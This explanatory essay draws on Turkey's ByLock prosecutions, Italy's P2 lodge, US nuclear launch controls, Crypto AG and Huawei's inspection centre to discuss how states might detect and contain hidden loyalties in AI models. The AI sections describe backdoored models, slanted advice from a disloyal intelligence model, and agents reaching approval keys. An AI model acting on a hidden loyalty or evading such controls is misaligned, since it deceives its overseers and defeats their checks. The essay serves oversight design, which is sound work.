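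Accounts were hard to link to people because ByLock did not ask for a name or phone number. In early 2016 the agency gained access to the app's server in Lithuania. Investigators later searched Turkish internet providers' records for connections to the server's nine addresses and matched each connection to a subscriber. But in November 2014 ByLock's administrator had blocked many Turkish addresses, so people in Turkey had to connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where a connection comes from. Investigators could identify only those who had connected before they needed a VPN, or whose VPN had briefly failed. This method probably worked best on careless users, and an officer plotting a coup had more reason to be careful than a schoolteacher.

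By March 2017 the list of suspected ByLock users had 129,862 names. That December the authorities removed 11,480 people, almost 9%, because a trap application called Mor Beyin ("Purple Brain") had connected their phones to ByLock's server without their knowledge. Someone who knows what sign investigators are looking for can make innocent people show it too.

The agency had started sharing data from the server with the police and other bodies by May 2016, two months before the coup attempt, but prosecutors did not receive a list of users until December. Turkey therefore already had its main evidence about the network when the coup attempt began, but had not yet used it to identify users by name.

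Prosecutors also used even weaker signs, such as accounts at Bank Asya, which was linked to the movement, and membership of unions that had been legal at the time. Serkan Gölge, a Turkish-American scientist who worked for NASA, spent nearly four years in prison and under house arrest, partly because he owned a one-dollar bill, which the government regarded as a sign of membership in the movement.

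The search reached far beyond the army. One decree in September 2016 dismissed 50,875 civil servants, of whom 28,163 worked for the education ministry, mostly as teachers. In all, the state suspended or dismissed more than 160,000 public employees, including judges and police officers, and the armed forces expelled more than 20,000 people. According to the justice ministry, courts had convicted more than 126,000 people over alleged links to the movement by 2025. Muižnieks had warned early on that the danger from a soldier, an intelligence officer or a judge "cannot be compared" with the risk from a teacher.

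### Why an accurate test can flag mostly innocent people

Even a good test will mostly flag innocent people if the network is small enough. Suppose that an army has 10,000 officers, that 1% of them belong to a secret network, and that a test gives the right answer 95% of the time for members and non-members alike. (These figures are illustrative. Nobody knows the true ones for Turkey.)

The test flags 95 of the 100 members and misses five. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 other officers, which is 495 people. It flags 590 officers in total, of whom only 95 are members:

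95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

The chance that a flagged officer is guilty depends heavily on how common members are among the people tested. If one officer in a hundred belonged to the network, a test that is "95% accurate" would be wrong about roughly five out of six of the officers it flagged. If one in ten belonged, about 68% of those flagged would be members. It therefore makes sense to test only groups that investigators already have good reason to suspect, rather than all of a country's teachers.

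A second test can help a lot. If investigators gave the 590 flagged officers another test that was equally accurate, and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 90 members and 25 non-members would fail both. Almost 80% of the people still under suspicion would then be members. But the evidence Turkish prosecutors used as corroboration was not independent. A teacher with friends in the movement might have had the app, the bank account and the union card all for the same innocent reason.

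### The teacher from Kayseri

Yüksel Yalçınkaya taught at a state school in Kayseri. The authorities suspended him a week after the coup attempt, dismissed him soon afterwards and arrested him in September 2016. A court sentenced him to six years and three months in prison for membership of an armed terrorist organisation, and his appeals failed. The court treated his use of ByLock, which he denied, as decisive evidence. It treated his Bank Asya account and his membership of a teachers' union and an educational association as corroboration. He said he had needed the account to receive his pay for an education ministry project and had given children free chess lessons at the association.

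The police did not produce a detailed report on his ByLock account until October 2020, after his last appeal in Turkey had failed. They found that the account had six contacts and had sent one message, a greeting with his name. It had received one message, "Hello teacher", eight months later from a different person. It had also received group emails that praised the movement and encouraged people to raise money for it. If the account was his, he probably had some connection with the movement, but none of this comes close to showing that he knew of a plan to use force.

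In September 2023 the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, ruled in his favour. The judges found by 11 votes to 6 that Turkey had violated the rule against punishment without law, by 16 to 1 that it had denied him a fair trial, and unanimously that it had violated his freedom of association (court press release, *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences*, 2023).

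The European court accepted that ByLock was no ordinary commercial app and that using it could suggest some link with the movement. But under Turkish law, people are guilty of membership in an armed terrorist organisation only if they belong to it knowingly and willingly and share its purpose. The Turkish courts had inferred all of this from use of the app, regardless of what a person had written or to whom. The European judges said this created "an almost automatic presumption of guilt", which a defendant could hardly rebut. The inference also contradicted the Court of Cassation's own account of the seven layers, because some suspects said the app had spread to the movement's lower levels, where people might not have known its aims.

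The fair-trial ruling concerned who could check the evidence. Yalçınkaya never got access to the raw data from the server, and the Turkish courts did not explain why or properly address his doubts about its reliability. A Dutch IT company had found that the intelligence agency's report lacked the digital fingerprints and handling records an outsider would need to confirm that nobody had altered the data.

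Because the problem was systemic, the court told Turkey to address it beyond this one case. More than 8,000 similar complaints were already pending before the court. Euronews (2023) reported that the Turkish justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, called the judgment "unacceptable" and accused the court of exceeding its jurisdiction by re-examining evidence that Turkish courts had found sufficient.

The European court has since applied the same reasoning to large groups of people. In July 2025 it ruled for 239 people, as Courthouse News reported in *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025). Three more judgments in September 2026 covered 947 people, according to *AİHM’den Türkiye aleyhine emsal karar* (2026), from Samanyolu Haber, an outlet close to the movement. In response, Mustafa Yeneroğlu, an independent member of the Turkish parliament, called for a law allowing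 retrials for people convicted on this basis, as Haberler reported in *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* (2026).

Few people have cleared their names so far. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026) gives Turkish government figures for the 2,659 people covered by four of the court's 2025 judgments. Turkish courts had granted 1,499 of 1,598 requests for a retrial, but by October 2026 only 24 of the reopened cases had ended in a final acquittal. The outlet is sympathetic to the movement and emphasizes the figure of 24. The other cases were still before trial or appeal courts, so the low figure reflects slow proceedings and is little guide to their outcome. In December 2026 the committee of governments that supervises the court's judgments again urged Turkey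 to fix the underlying problem.

### When the people searching have loyalties of their own

Turkey had already searched its army for disloyal officers once before, and the people who ran that search later came under suspicion themselves. In the Sledgehammer case, a court in 2012 convicted more than 300 military officers of plotting a coup in 2003. Some of the computer files used as evidence supposedly dated from 2003 but showed traces of software released years later. The officers were acquitted at a retrial in 2015. By then the government was blaming Gülenists in the police and the judiciary for fabricating the evidence. Turkish police later reported that 52 judges who had worked on Sledgehammer and two similar cases had used ByLock. If the government is right, a secret network used a search for disloyal officers to remove its rivals from the army.

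The search after 2016 also had political uses. Osman Kavala, a businessman and human rights defender, has been in prison since October 2017. Prosecutors accused him of trying to overthrow the government during protests in 2013 and in connection with the 2016 coup attempt. In August 2026 the European Court of Human Rights found by 15 votes to 2 that Turkey had detained and convicted him for the ulterior purpose of silencing him. In *Türkiye must release Mr Kavala immediately* (2026), the court placed his case in a wider pattern of prosecutions of opponents and journalists, and found that weaknesses in the independence of Turkish courts made it easier for the executive to influence sensitive cases. Accusations of disloyalty were believable because there had been a real coup attempt, and this made them more useful to those in power.

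### Italy's P2 lodge

Italy discovered a secret network in its security services by finding a list. In March 1981, police searched the Tuscan premises of Licio Gelli, a businessman who led a Masonic lodge called Propaganda Due, or P2. Magistrates had ordered the search for an inquiry into the banker Michele Sindona. The list they found had 962 names, including government ministers, members of parliament, senior military officers and the heads of both the military and the civilian secret services. The government fell within weeks.

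Vetting had not caught these people, and ordinary procedures could hardly have done so, because the officials in charge of looking for hidden networks were on the list themselves. Pietro Musumeci, a P2 member and the deputy director of military intelligence, had recently helped to mislead investigators after a bomb killed 85 people at Bologna's railway station. His plot included leaving a suitcase of explosives and hoax documents on a train. The magistrates succeeded partly because they were outside the security services and were investigating something else.

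The list had limits as evidence. Some of the people on it denied being members, and the numbering suggested that other names were missing. A name on the list also did not show what that person had done for the lodge, and in 1994 a Rome court acquitted the lodge's leaders of political conspiracy. But the list gave investigators specific claims to check against receipts, letters and careers. The government could also remove the heads of the secret services without first screening everyone who worked for them.

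In January 1982 Italy dissolved the lodge and passed a law banning associations that hide their existence, their aims and activities, or their members, and that work to interfere with public bodies. Organisers face up to five years in prison and members up to two, and public employees can lose their jobs. The law does not require proof that members planned violence, which Turkish prosecutors needed and mostly lacked. It also lets people belong to an unpopular movement that operates openly.

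Turkey had documents to work from, as Italy did, and not only a test. The seized ByLock server held millions of messages, and investigators who read them could learn who gave instructions to whom. The injustice came mainly from courts that convicted people for appearing in the server's records without asking what those records showed about them.

### What carries over to AI models

Signs of loyalty in an AI model can mislead in similar ways. A model that speaks well of its developer may have picked this up from ordinary training data, just as a teacher may have opened an account at a suspect bank for ordinary reasons. A rival could imitate Mor Beyin by planting text online that makes a competitor's model look disloyal. Auditors who find suspicious behaviour still have to establish whether it consistently helps a particular actor and whether anyone put it there on purpose.

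The answer to the second question is more likely to be in documents. For a model, these would be records of its training data, the history of changes to its code, its standing instructions and the messages of the people who worked on it. A state that can only question the finished model is like an investigator who can interview officers but cannot search Gelli's office. The state needs a legal right to see the developer's records and someone independent to use that right, in case the hidden beneficiary is an official.

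A model is easier to investigate than an officer in several ways. Auditors can repeat a test thousands of times to remove errors due to chance, though this will not expose a loyalty that the test never triggers. The ability to copy a model may be more valuable, because a state can give identical copies to several teams that do not trust one another. It can also give a copy to the supplier, so that the accused party can examine the evidence, which Yalçınkaya could not do. Auditors can also examine a model's weights and internal activity, which have no human equivalent, but experiments with planted loyalties suggest that they cannot yet rely on this alone.

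Wrongly rejecting a model also does less harm than wrongly punishing a person. A ministry can stop using a model without sending anyone to prison, so it can reasonably act on evidence that would be far too weak to convict someone. An official could also use that low standard to get rid of an inconvenient supplier, so the ministry would have to give the supplier a way to contest the decision.

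## Nuclear weapons: controls that do not depend on the operator's loyalty

After the 2016 coup attempt, Turkey tried to identify every disloyal officer and official, and punished many people on very weak evidence. A state can instead assume that it will overlook some disloyal people and design its controls so that none of them can do much harm alone. The United States relies heavily on this approach for its nuclear weapons, because one unauthorised act could kill millions of people.

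### Why soldiers obey

An army strong enough to protect a state is usually strong enough to seize it. Feaver's *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996) treats this as the basic problem of civilian control and asks how a country can have an army that can do anything its civilian leaders ask but does only what they authorise. *Huntington's The Soldier and the State at Fifty* (No Left Turns, 2007) describes the same paradox, in which people create "an institution of violence" because they fear outsiders and then have to fear the institution itself.

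Samuel Huntington had given the best-known answer in 1957, in *The Soldier and the State*. He wanted civilians to leave officers alone in purely military matters, so that officers would develop a strong professional identity and stay out of politics. The army would then fight well but have little political power. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether Feaver's ideas suit African democracies, points out that Huntington's main rival, the sociologist Morris Janowitz, also relied on officers submitting voluntarily, but because they share society's values. The closest AI equivalent is to train a model to have good values and then trust it, which offers no protection if someone has tampered with the training.

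Feaver's own theory, set out in *Armed Servants* (2003), relies less on character. It borrows from economics the idea of a principal, who assigns a task, and an agent, who carries it out. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal, so the principal can't easily tell whether the agent is doing it properly. Feaver calls obedience "working" and disobedience "shirking", even when the officers are busily pursuing their own goals. Civilian leaders decide how closely to monitor the army. Officers decide whether to obey partly by estimating whether the leaders would notice shirking and punish it.

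A simplified version fits in one line. Suppose that an officer would gain *g* by disobeying, that leaders would notice with probability *d* and punish what they noticed with probability *q*, and that the punishment would cost the officer *c*. The officer then has a material reason to disobey if

*g* > *d* × *q* × *c*

If leaders notice half of all disobedience and punish half of what they notice, disobedience carries only a one-in-four chance of punishment. Economists usually assume that punishment is automatic. Feaver dropped that assumption because a government may not dare to punish a popular general.

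The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* describes Feaver's evidence against Huntington. During the Cold War, American civilians constantly interfered in military matters and the officer corps became more political. The United States still prevailed, without the arrangement Huntington had considered essential. This is stronger evidence against Huntington's explanation than for Feaver's.

For an AI model, *c* is hard to estimate. A ministry can threaten a developer with prosecution, but nobody knows whether a model with a hidden loyalty would treat retraining or deletion as a penalty. The ministry can still monitor the model, and it can reduce *g*, as most of the nuclear controls do, by ensuring that disobedience achieves very little.

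### Locks, pairs and codes

In the early 1960s the United States had nuclear weapons across Europe, many of them assigned to allied forces. American officials worried about "an Ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", phrases quoted by the National Security Archive. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, including those held by US forces.

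The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order and a memo from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four possible aims for the locks: stopping one deranged person, meeting the legal and political requirements for US control, preventing American or allied troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis, and making a weapon useless to anyone who stole it. Wiesner thought each aim was technically harder than the one before. The last would require developing weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock.

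Such a lock is officially called a permissive action link. It prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, explains that some early links were mechanical combination locks, while recent ones take codes of 6 or 12 digits and permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The locks are meant to stop people who have a weapon but no authority to use it, so their value depends on who has the code. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold it, even the American officer guarding the weapon. If that officer held the code, the weapon would be as ready for use as before, but the lock would not stop the officer from using it.

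The two-person rule guards against someone acting alone. Under *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, at least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. A person who watches an AI agent without understanding what it is doing would not meet this standard.

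The department also screens everyone who works with the weapons. Officials investigate the candidate's background, health, personnel file and qualifications, and hold an interview. They repeat the evaluation periodically, because a reliable recruit may not stay reliable, and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard. (Some proposals would vet AI models as insiders in a similar way.)

Screening depends on judging loyalty, so it will let some disloyal people through. The two-person rule makes these mistakes much less dangerous. If, for illustration, one in a thousand certified people is disloyal and the military pairs them at random, only about one pair in a million would consist of two disloyal people. Such pairs would be more common if conspirators could choose their partners. Two copies of the same AI model would share any hidden loyalty, so the chance that both are disloyal would still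 be one in a thousand, and the second copy would add no protection.

Crews also need to know that an order is genuine. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the steps. The president contacts a military command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon, and proves his identity with a code printed on a plastic card. The centre turns the order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. The crews open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. On a submarine, the launch reportedly requires four people. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five two-person crews, and the missiles launch if two of those crews turn their keys.

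### Always and never

People who work with nuclear weapons talk about the "always/never rule". A weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never go off otherwise. Safety standards require that, in normal conditions, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. But almost any measure that makes an unauthorised launch harder also adds a way for an authorised launch to fail.

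The missile crews illustrate this conflict. Because two of the five crews are enough to launch the missiles, a single rogue crew cannot do so, and four crews would have to refuse to stop a launch. If the Air Force required four crews, it would take four rogue crews to launch without permission, but any two could block a genuine order. In general, if a launch needs *k* of the five crews, then *k* disloyal crews can cause one and 6 − *k* can prevent one, so raising *k* makes an unauthorised launch harder but a genuine order easier to block. The low threshold favours "always", and the unlock codes in the message provide much of the protection for "never".

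Presidents have also given up some control to make sure the country could respond to an attack. Communications in the 1950s were so poor that an order might not get through in time. In 1956 President Eisenhower gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States, and in 1959 he allowed certain commanders to respond to other major attacks if they could not reach him. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in January 1961 that a subordinate commander could therefore start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Until 1968, standing orders provided for an automatic full nuclear response against the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal advance permission ended in 1992. By then, better warning and communications had made it less necessary.

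Locks do not protect against a commander who has both the codes and permission to use them. Bellovin quotes one of General Thomas Power's deputies, who used to worry that Power "was not stable". Power was the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles.

### The generals' resistance and the eight zeros

The military strongly opposed the locks because officers resented the suggestion that they were untrustworthy and feared that a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, adds that senior generals disliked Kennedy and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them, although the order was originally aimed at host countries and at bases that enemy forces might overrun. They accepted the locks once they saw that locks would let them put small nuclear weapons near the front without the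 risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

Installation was slow. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision about the Minuteman, a missile kept in silos in the United States, until a feasibility report was ready. In 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks. The navy's submarine missiles did not all have coded controls until 1997.

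Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that the lock on those missiles had been useless for years because its code was 00000000 and every crew knew it. After press reports repeated the claim, the House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true. The military answered that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

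Blair (2015) replied by citing Air Force manuals. Under the 1973 manual, crews were to keep the code wheels at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and its launch checklist had no step for entering a different code. The instruction to insert an unlock code first appeared in the 1978 edition. Blair also quoted Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes removing the enabling code from the launch centres. From then on, crews would receive it only as part of a genuine launch order.

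Blair's account is more convincing. The words "under normal conditions" could allow for the Air Force's denial, but a crew that never had to enter a different code would have launched with the wheels at zero. The official history also makes the exact digits less important, because if the code was already in the launch centre, the lock could not stop the people there.

The reason for the change is also in dispute. According to Blair, Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews. That meant letting one officer sleep during a shift, so it needed a real lock to make up for relaxing the two-person rule. (He says officers had been sleeping on duty all along.) Bellovin credits Blair, who he says alerted Congress. The official history supports Blair's account, though his complaints may have added to the pressure. A proper lock arrived about 15 years after the first Minutemen, and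 anyone who had checked only that a lock was installed would have missed the problem.

### The president has no second key

All these controls restrain subordinates, thieves and forgers, but not the president, who can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's agreement. The code on the card only proves who is calling. The National Security Council wrote the president's authority into policy in 1948. Knight-Boyle traces it to President Truman, who wanted to keep a trigger-happy general from using the weapons. Senior officers may advise the president, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they must then transmit and carry out the order.

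Officers have a legal duty to refuse an illegal order, but crews underground cannot tell whether an order is legal because they don't know why the president gave it. In practice the duty falls on a few senior officers at the command centre and at Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle he found it implausible that these officers would simply go along with an illegal order. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon planner, was more worried about a president who became erratic during a war, when it is much easier to argue that a strike is lawful.

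Officials who feared what a president might do have improvised checks on his power to launch nuclear weapons. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the military to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if President Nixon ordered a launch. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, told those involved in nuclear command to call him if an order came. Nobody lower down had to obey either instruction, and neither man had a clear legal way to stop the president.

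According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, earlier reforms were meant to prevent unauthorised launches, while current proposals are meant to prevent an unwise first strike. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025 would require Congress to approve a first strike. The national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose that the defense secretary certify that an order is genuine and the attorney general certify that it is legal, unless the country is under attack.

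Knight-Boyle doubts that a second key would work. It might be unconstitutional, it would give an unelected official a veto, and the country could be unable to respond if that official were dead or out of reach. The defense secretary would also be a weak check because he or she owes the job to the president. Delay is a serious concern when missiles are already on their way, since the president may have less than ten minutes to decide. It is much less of a concern for a first strike that the president proposes without warning, because there is usually time to ask a second person. The harder problem is finding someone who is independent of the president and has a right to say no.

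### Separate keys for an AI model

An AI version of these controls would begin with a list of acts that would do serious damage if unauthorised, such as firing a weapon, transferring money, changing who can read a secret file or replacing the model. The model could prepare any of these acts, but separate software that it could not alter would carry them out only after people in two different offices had each entered a key.

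The keys would have to stay out of the model's reach. US rules forbid designers to store the human-intent signal inside a nuclear weapon, so a person always has to enter it. An AI agent that could find both keys on the network would be in the same position as a Minuteman crew before 1977.

Who controls the key-holders also matters. The supplier that trains the model should not write the software that checks the keys or keep a master key for maintenance. The official in charge of an operation should not be able to appoint both key-holders. Restraining a head of government would require giving at least one key to someone that leader cannot dismiss, such as a judge or a legislative committee. The Soviet Union turned down an American offer of lock technology in 1971 and divided control of its weapons among the military, the KGB and a political officer. That arrangement resembles counterbalancing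 and has the same weakness if all the parties ultimately answer to one leader.

A two-person rule should probably apply first to changes to the model, such as installing an update or rewriting its standing instructions. These changes are rarely urgent, so waiting for a second person's approval would do little harm, and the rule could stop an official or a contractor from quietly adding a hidden loyalty. It would not help if the loyalty were already in the update when the supplier delivered it, because both people would approve the update without knowing about the loyalty.

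Speed is a serious obstacle to requiring a second person's approval for the use of force. With Maven's help, US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. The second person would have to understand each strike well enough to object, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day may soon stop reading them. If they did, the requirement would offer about as much protection as a lock with a code of eight zeros. Commanders would also ask for advance permission to let the model act alone when there was no time for approval, much as they did in the 1950s.

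### Advice is harder to lock

Bellovin advises security engineers to find the one path that every attack must take and block it. A nuclear weapon has such a path because it cannot detonate without an arming signal. But a disloyal intelligence model can do harm without sending that signal or holding a key. If it tones down a warning or leaves out a name, the officials who hold the keys may turn them willingly because they believe a false picture of the situation.

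Feaver's theory covers human advisers of this kind. *Agency Theory* compares them to a mechanic who recommends expensive repairs to a customer who can't tell whether the car needs them. Generals who dislike a proposed mission can exaggerate its cost, and civilians may not know enough to dispute it.

Harry Truman's first briefing on the atomic bomb shows how much the writer of a report can settle in advance. Truman learned about the project only after becoming president in April 1945. In the memo he prepared for the briefing, General Leslie Groves assumed that the United States would use the bomb and named Japan as the target. Some historians argue that Truman never really made the decision but inherited these assumptions. A disloyal adviser could use the same method, though Groves was not secretly serving anyone else. Presidents today still depend on what others have prepared, and would probably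 choose from a short list of strike options. Planners simplified that list after President Carter complained that the original was too complicated to use quickly.

The nuclear system does have one safeguard for information. Before officers tell the president with high confidence that missiles are coming, they compare data from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and ground radar. A fault in one is unlikely to produce the same false alarm in the other. A ministry could likewise ask for a second analysis from people or models with different training and source material. This works best on questions of fact, such as whether a missile is in flight. Two honest analysts can easily disagree about whether a rival is bluffing or a general deserves promotion, so a slanted answer to such a question may look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

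## Equipment that may serve its maker: Crypto AG and the Huawei inspection centre

The American nuclear controls work only if the locks, codes and communications equipment do what their makers promise. Few governments can build all their own equipment, so most depend on suppliers that might secretly work for someone else. For almost half a century the CIA owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world, and few of its customers knew. Britain later tried to manage a similar risk with the Chinese company Huawei by having security-cleared specialists inspect its telecoms products.

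### How the CIA came to own Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, the founder of Crypto AG, made his fortune selling a portable cipher machine to the US Army during the Second World War. Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, used leaked internal histories by the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, to describe what happened next. In 1951 Hagelin agreed over dinner in Washington to sell his best models only to countries the United States approved, and to sell older, weaker machines to everyone else. In 1967 the company released an electronic model, the H-460, whose inner workings the US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed.

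The CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG in 1970 for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners behind shell companies and bearer shares, which could be registered without the owners' names. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement. The BND sold its half to the CIA in 1993 because it feared exposure, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

More than 120 countries used Crypto's equipment, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American dictatorships. The company always made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for the rest. At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded had passed through Crypto machines.

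The rigged machines did not transmit anything extra that a suspicious customer could have caught. A cipher machine of this kind combines each letter of a message with a character from a long stream that looks random. If *m* is a letter, written as a number, and *k* is the matching character of the stream, the machine sends *c* = *m* + *k*. When the stream repeats itself, two letters from different places share the same *k*, and an eavesdropper can subtract one from the other:

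*c*₁ − *c*₂ = (*m*₁ + *k*) − (*m*₂ + *k*) = *m*₁ − *m*₂

The secret stream cancels out, leaving the difference between two letters of ordinary language, which gives codebreakers a good chance of working out both. In the mid-1960s an NSA analyst, Peter Jenks, realised that a well-designed circuit could produce a stream that appeared endless but repeated often enough for the agency's computers to exploit. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, but it could sometimes decrypt them in seconds instead of months.

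### The customers who had doubts

The Soviet Union and China suspected that Crypto had ties to the West and never bought its machines. Not buying was the safest response, but only countries that could make good cipher machines themselves had that option.

Crypto engineer Peter Frutiger travelled to Damascus several times to deal with Syria's complaints about its equipment. He apparently repaired the weaknesses without permission. The NSA noticed that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages and complained to Crypto's chief executive, who fired Frutiger in 1977.

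Argentina concluded in 1982 that its Crypto machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War. Crypto AG sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor whom the CIA and the BND had recruited as the company's scientific adviser. Widman told the Argentines that the NSA had probably broken an old device for scrambling speech, but that their main Crypto machine was "unbreakable". The Argentines kept buying from the company. They had good reason to think that someone was reading their messages, but they could not tell which device was at fault and relied on the supplier for the answer.

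Iran's suspicions grew in 1986, when President Reagan publicly described messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines too. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Buehler, and held him for nine months. Buehler couldn't reveal that the machines were rigged, because nobody had told him. Iran released him for $1 million, which the BND secretly provided, and went back to buying Crypto equipment almost immediately.

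Customers were unlikely to discover the rigging through their own tests, because the owners had planned for such tests. Miller reports that, according to the BND's history, the rigged designs had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if anyone did find a flaw, "easily masked as implementation or human errors".

Crypto's engineers understood more than most of its customers: they could see that the designs were weak, but they did not know who wanted them that way. Two of them, Juerg Spoerndli and Mengia Caflisch, tested one device and became convinced they could break it by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. Caflisch later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA worried about being unable to read it. The factory put it into 50 machines before executives noticed, and the company sold those machines to banks. When the chief executive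 hinted to a few of the engineers that Crypto was not entirely free to act as it wished, they assumed that the German government was imposing limits.

### What the Swiss authorities found, and who kept quiet

Switzerland investigated Crypto twice without finding an answer. The GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees the Swiss intelligence services, reconstructed both attempts in 2020. In 1977 the company's former head of research and development told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and were weakening the machines it exported. The police asked the army's signals office for help. The office wanted to examine a machine sold abroad, but it took until 1982 to get one from a neighbouring country. A year later it concluded that it could neither prove the accusation nor rule it out. The circuit did not match the user manual, which was suspicious, but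 the office then turned to machines in use in Switzerland.

The police tried again after Buehler went to the press. In 1994 they questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company, only two of whom could describe any manipulation. The search for the owners ended at a Liechtenstein foundation that held West German money. In the final report, in May 1995, the police admitted that they had not found out who owned Crypto.

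By then Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known for more than a year, since the autumn of 1993, that American and German intelligence owned the company and that some exported machines were weak. It told neither the police nor the defence minister. It collected technical details so that it could read other countries' messages itself, and later did so with American consent. Inside the service, only the chief and one or two others knew at any one time. No defence minister learned of the arrangement until 2019. The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto did, according to the translated summary in *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020).

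Other governments also kept the secret because they benefited from it. Several European intelligence services exchanged the details of Crypto's weakened algorithms. An agency that discovers a hidden loyalty in a product may prefer to exploit it rather than disclose it, especially if most of the victims are foreigners.

The committee believes that Crypto never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, partly because Swiss officials could inspect and influence the designs. It argues that officials can do this only when a supplier develops and makes its products in Switzerland. But equipment made in Switzerland still has to be inspected properly. Another Swiss company, Omnisec, sold insecure equipment to federal agencies, including the intelligence services. Officials found the problem at some point between 2002 and 2008 and fixed it.

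### An inspection centre that Huawei owned

By 2010 Huawei's equipment was in important parts of Britain's telecoms networks. That November the company and the government opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products they examined. An oversight board for the centre was set up in 2014. By 2019 the head of the NCSC chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair and other members from the government and the telecoms industry.

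The centre's staff had far better access than any of Crypto's customers had. They could read Huawei's source code and ask for hardware to test. In 2018 they completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems. The centre normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected telecoms operators and Huawei at the same time. But in 2019 it delayed telling Huawei the full details of one flaw so that Britain could protect itself first.

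Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre. It looked at money, hiring, planning and reporting, but not at the quality of the technical work. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* describes some signs of dependence. Huawei was late to renew the letter that gave the centre's managing director authority over budgets and staff. It also delivered late six of the nine pieces of hardware requested in 2020, and a contractual matter that year limited the NCSC's freedom to choose products. The board was satisfied that none of this had compromised the centre's independence. Its reports were so critical of Huawei that it is hard to believe the company controlled them.

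### Was the inspected code the code in the network?

Telecoms equipment does not run source code directly, and this made the inspections much less conclusive than they appear. The process had four steps:

1. Huawei's programmers wrote the source code.
2. Software tools, including a compiler, turned it into a binary, the instructions that a machine can run.
3. British telecoms operators installed the binary in their networks.
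4. Inspectors in Banbury read the source code that Huawei had given them.

This process did not guarantee that the code in step 4 was the code that had gone into step 2. Huawei could have sent the inspectors one version and built the product from another, deliberately or by accident. Inspectors can check for this by building the product themselves from the source code and comparing the result with the binary in the network. If the two are equivalent, the inspectors have read the code that the product was built from.

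The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* explains why this proved impractical on any useful scale in 2018. The computers Huawei used to build its products contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some tools were so old that their makers no longer supported them, and some could produce different output from the same source code. Components with the same version number differed significantly. Huawei managed a repeatable build of one of the four products chosen for a trial, but no British operator could use that version because it was incompatible with the other software in their networks.

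The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) later reported that inspectors had matched eight builds to their source code. But each match was still a special project rather than part of Huawei's normal process, so the NCSC doubted that the progress would last. Huawei also supplied different versions of the same product to different customers, so in 2019 inspectors had to examine five versions of one 5G base station for four operators.

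A match would not have shown that the code was safe. Much of the code was poor, and some products still contained serious flaws that inspectors had reported in earlier versions. The board could therefore offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. Even that assurance depended on the centre having already found so many of the defects.

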